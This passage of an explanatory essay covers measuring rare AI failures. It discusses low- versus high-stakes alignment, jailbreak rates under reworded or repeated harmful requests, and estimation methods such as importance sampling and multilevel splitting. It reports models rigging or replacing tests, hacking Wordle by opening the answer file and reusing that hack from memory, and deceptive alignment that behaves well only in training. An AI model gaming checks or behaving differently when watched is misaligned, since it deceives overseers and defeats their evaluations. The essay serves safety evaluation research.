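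Whether a thousand cases are tolerable depends on how much harm any one of them could do. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes *low-stakes* settings, where a small number of decisions can't matter much, from *high-stakes* settings, where a single decision can be disastrous. *Low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of notes, defines a setting as low-stakes if there is a limit on how much the results of different actions at one moment can differ, assuming that the AI behaves as intended afterwards.

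When stakes are low, developers can correct mistakes after they happen, because bad decisions in the meantime do limited damage. Developers can keep training on recent outputs, so if users start asking for different things, the training data soon include the new requests. The main remaining difficulty is getting the reward right, and an exploit means the reward is wrong. Continual training with faulty tests would reinforce the exploit whenever it appeared, so an exploit that was too rare to do harm might become common enough to matter.

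Harm can also build up from many minor cases. Christiano's post *low stakes alignment* describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. An AI could still cause great harm there if people couldn't understand what each piece was doing. A thousand programs with rigged tests could cause harm in this way if a company kept building on them without realising that the tests no longer checked anything.

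Christiano makes the low-stakes assumption to work on an easier problem first, and he doesn't expect it to hold in practice. In a high-stakes setting, the chance of having any cases matters more than the average number. For a 99 per cent chance of no case in a billion uses, the probability per use must be about one in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times lower than in the running example.

### What can raise the rate after training

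A probability measured on one set of prompts may be far too low for another. Angell and colleagues asked the language model Grok-3 to reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model that would receive them. One request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to the original wording about once in eight million attempts, but to the most effective rewording 28 per cent of the time.

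Choosing the worst of 25 rewordings exaggerates the typical effect. The figure for the original wording is much too small for the researchers to have checked by direct sampling, but they confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers after fewer samples. An ordinary user might come across such a wording by accident, and a hostile user could search for one.

Wu and Hilton describe a harder case, *deceptive alignment*, in which a model looks for clues about whether it is in training and behaves well only there. Its bad behaviour would almost never appear on training prompts but could be common after deployment. They suggest testing for this on inputs drawn from a distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input at least a tiny probability. The test would then have to detect behaviour that is very rare on those inputs, even if it would be frequent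 after deployment.

Instructions can make exploits rarer, but they may not eliminate them. In the puzzle games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, models hacked less when told to follow the rules, and less still when explicitly forbidden to hack, but some hacking remained. Telling a model that its existence depended on winning had little effect overall, though Claude and Gemini hacked less.

### Asking again

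Sampling the same model repeatedly on the same prompt raises the chance of getting at least one bad output. Angell and colleagues tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard benchmark. They first took one answer per request, choosing the most likely token at every step. Then they sampled 10,000 answers per request and counted the requests that received at least one harmful answer.

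| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A language model judged whether the answers were harmful, and with this many samples even rare mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63 per cent of the requests, even if the model being tested were perfectly safe. Olmo's result suggests that false alarms were rarer than this, at least on Olmo's answers. But they could still account for some of the increase, and the researchers acknowledge that such judges make errors.

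Few users will submit the same question 10,000 times, but a program might. A coding tool that requests new attempts until one passes the tests will select exploits just as best-of-n sampling does.

Many different users can have the same effect by asking once each. Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one bad answer across a large set of queries could be high even when no individual query was likely to produce one. In that case, blocking the most dangerous queries would not be enough.

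### A second round of training

Any protection from Proposition 2 applies only to one training run. If developers train the model further, the new run starts from whatever probability the exploit has by then, and it may use different tasks and a different reward. Someone who downloads an open model can also train it on tasks that its developers never considered.

Filtering can make a rare exploit more common in the next model's training data. Suppose a model solves a hard task honestly once in 10,000 attempts and exploits the tests once in a million. If developers keep only the programs that pass, exploits make up about 1 per cent of the examples kept for that task, close to the 1.2 per cent that led several models to cheat in *Countdown-Code*. Collecting a hundred passing programs would take about a million attempts, so the danger is greatest when developers generate attempts on a very large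 scale.

### Long tasks and memory

An AI agent working on a long task can remember an exploit and use it again. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested this with Wordle, a word-guessing game. It hid the answer in a file and counted opening the file as a hack. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 series of ten games and kept their memory of earlier games in the series. Two other models never hacked in this set-up.

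The three models often played several games before the first hack. After that, they almost always hacked again, far more often than their overall rate. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* calls hacking "addictive", but the comparison doesn't prove that the first hack caused the later ones. Some series may have started in a way that made the model more likely to explore the files. Memory is still a plausible cause, because after the first hack it contains the location of the answer and evidence that using it works. Erasing the memory after the first hack in some of the series would have tested this better.

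If one hack leads to more, the harm is much greater than a low rate per step suggests. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, and at each step the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of discovering an exploit. If it forgets each discovery, the expected number of exploited steps is 0.001 per task. If it uses the exploit at every later step, the expected number is about 0.5. About one task in a thousand is affected either way, but when the agent keeps using the exploit, an affected task contains about 500 exploited steps on average.

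The hacks in this experiment were easy to find and quite common, so the results are evidence about what happens after the first hack, not about how often a very rare first hack would occur.

### What a clean test can rule out

The simplest way to measure how often a rare exploit occurs is to draw many samples and look for it. If the exploit appears in none of n independent samples, we can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below about 3/n, because an exploit with probability 3/n would have only a 5 per cent chance of never appearing.

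If a test of 10,000 samples finds no exploits, the probability of an exploit could therefore still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 exploits in a billion uses. Showing that the probability is below one in a million takes about 3 million samples with no exploits. Showing that it is below the high-stakes target of one in 100 billion would take about 300 billion.

These bounds also hold only if the test prompts match those in deployment and the check recognises every exploit. If the check always misses one kind of exploit, a clean result puts no limit on how often that kind occurs, however many samples the developers draw.

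### Making the rare event common

*Importance sampling* needs far fewer samples. It draws from a different distribution, in which the event is common, and corrects for the difference. Suppose a modified model produces an exploit half the time, and the original produces it once in a million attempts. Each sampled exploit counts as 0.000002, the ratio of the two probabilities, instead of 1. Since half the samples are exploits, the average is one in a million, and a few dozen samples are enough for a rough estimate.

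This works only if the modified model produces the same kinds of exploit as the original. If the original would replace the tests but the modified model tends to copy the expected answers, the estimate will usually be too low.

Wu and Hilton introduced this kind of estimation for language models in 2024. They estimated how often a small model, given random inputs, would rank a particular target token as the most likely next token. The model was deterministic, so they applied importance sampling to the inputs, using two methods. One favoured input tokens that had raised the target token's logit on average, and the other searched for whole inputs that gave the target token a high logit. They limited each method to 65,536 runs of the model.

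They also tested *activation extrapolation*, which works with activations, the numbers a network calculates internally. It doesn't need to find an input that triggers the event. The better version splits each recorded set of activations into two parts and treats the parts as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

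Importance sampling was more accurate in these tests, and both approaches were better than ordinary sampling. But importance sampling fails when nobody can find a triggering input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that turns its input into a code called a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate because the codes behave as if they were random.

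Parulekar and Liu tried another approach, *multilevel splitting*, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, published in July 2026. It breaks a very unlikely event into a series of more likely ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event could consist of nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and raises the threshold for the next step.

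On the same small models, importance sampling often estimated zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's activation method avoided this but tended to estimate too high. Multilevel splitting, a newer activation method, was less biased, although its errors varied more from token to token. It usually did better than Wu and Hilton's method when overestimates and underestimates were equally bad, but worse when underestimates were much more harmful than overestimates.

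Even the reference values are uncertain at this level, because for a one-in-a-billion event they rest on about four observed cases. The new method can also find activations that no actual text would produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe its estimates as evidence for diagnosis, not as a certificate of safety.

### From single tokens to whole answers

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request, which is closer to a real exploit. They create the unsafe version for importance sampling with *activation steering*, taking the average difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples and adding a multiple of it to its activations while the model writes. To keep the unsafe version from differing too much from the original, they can also mix the steered model with the original, or switch back to the original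 after the first few tokens.

With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and its estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. But 10,000 samples are too few to check estimates for much rarer events, since even a one-in-10,000 event would appear only once on average. The comparison also left out requests for which none of the 10,000 samples was harmful. Some of the paper's estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and these remain unchecked.

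Jones and colleagues estimate how risk grows with the number of queries. They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces a particular behaviour. After a mathematical transformation, the highest probabilities form roughly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit this line to the ten highest values in a small test set and extend it to a larger deployment.

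They tested this mainly on older Claude models, using requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was too low 72 per cent of the time.

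Jones and colleagues expect their forecasts to extend to a billion queries, a million times as many as in their largest test set, but checking this would be too expensive. The forecasts also assume that users will keep asking the same kinds of question, and the ten highest values can vary a good deal between small test sets.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) applies multilevel splitting to models without access to their internal workings. A second language model turns a list of random numbers into a 40-token prompt, and the method records how extreme the tested model's answer is. It then varies the prompts that produced the most extreme tenth of answers, keeps variants whose answers reach the same level, and repeats the process.

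Researchers looked for extremely long or repetitive answers. Using 3,700 queries, they estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6 with high reasoning effort had a probability of about 0.03 per cent of giving an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. For GPT-5.4, the estimate was 1.3 per cent. These figures don't describe ordinary use, because the prompts were artificial combinations of tokens. Using a different model to generate the prompts could change an estimate by a factor of a hundred.

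Multilevel splitting also needs a score that shows whether the model is getting closer to the behaviour. Answer length can serve as a score for overlong answers because it increases gradually. A program that replaces the tests either passes or fails, so someone would have to invent a score for partial progress, such as whether the model has looked for the test files.

### The exploit nobody has thought of

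The methods differ in how rare an event they have measured accurately, but all of them require a description of the event.

| Work | Checked against direct sampling | What the user must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100,000, on models of one to four layers | an exact token |
| *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* | the same range and models | an exact token |
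| Jones and colleagues | forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries | a particular output, keyword or choice |
| Angell and colleagues | down to about 1 in 10,000 | a judge, and examples for steering |
| Eshra and colleagues | four combinations of model and behaviour | a severity score and a threshold |

The description can be fairly broad. Angell and colleagues' judge recognises harmful answers in any wording, and Wu and Hilton suggest that a stronger model could check whether a program contains a bug. In the running example, developers could count every program that passes the normal tests but fails a more thorough hidden set. This would catch a program that replaced the normal tests, even if nobody had anticipated it.

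A broad check has to be extremely accurate to measure a very rare event. If the hidden tests wrongly reject one good program in 10,000, and the exploit occurs once in a million attempts, the tests will produce about a hundred false alarms for every exploit. A person could inspect the failures and remove the false alarms, but would not see any exploit that also passed the hidden tests.

An undiscovered exploit is even harder to measure with importance sampling, because the modified model has to produce it, and steering towards known ways of cheating may not make an unknown one more common. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length first, whereas an agent may need many steps to find and use an exploit. They explain how to extend the method to longer tasks but haven't tested it on them.

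Developers can instead search for new exploits directly, by optimising prompts or by training a copy of the model to cheat. Jones and colleagues warn that such searches can find behaviours too rare to occur in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place. Developers could measure and repair any exploit a search found, but they would have no estimate for any it missed.
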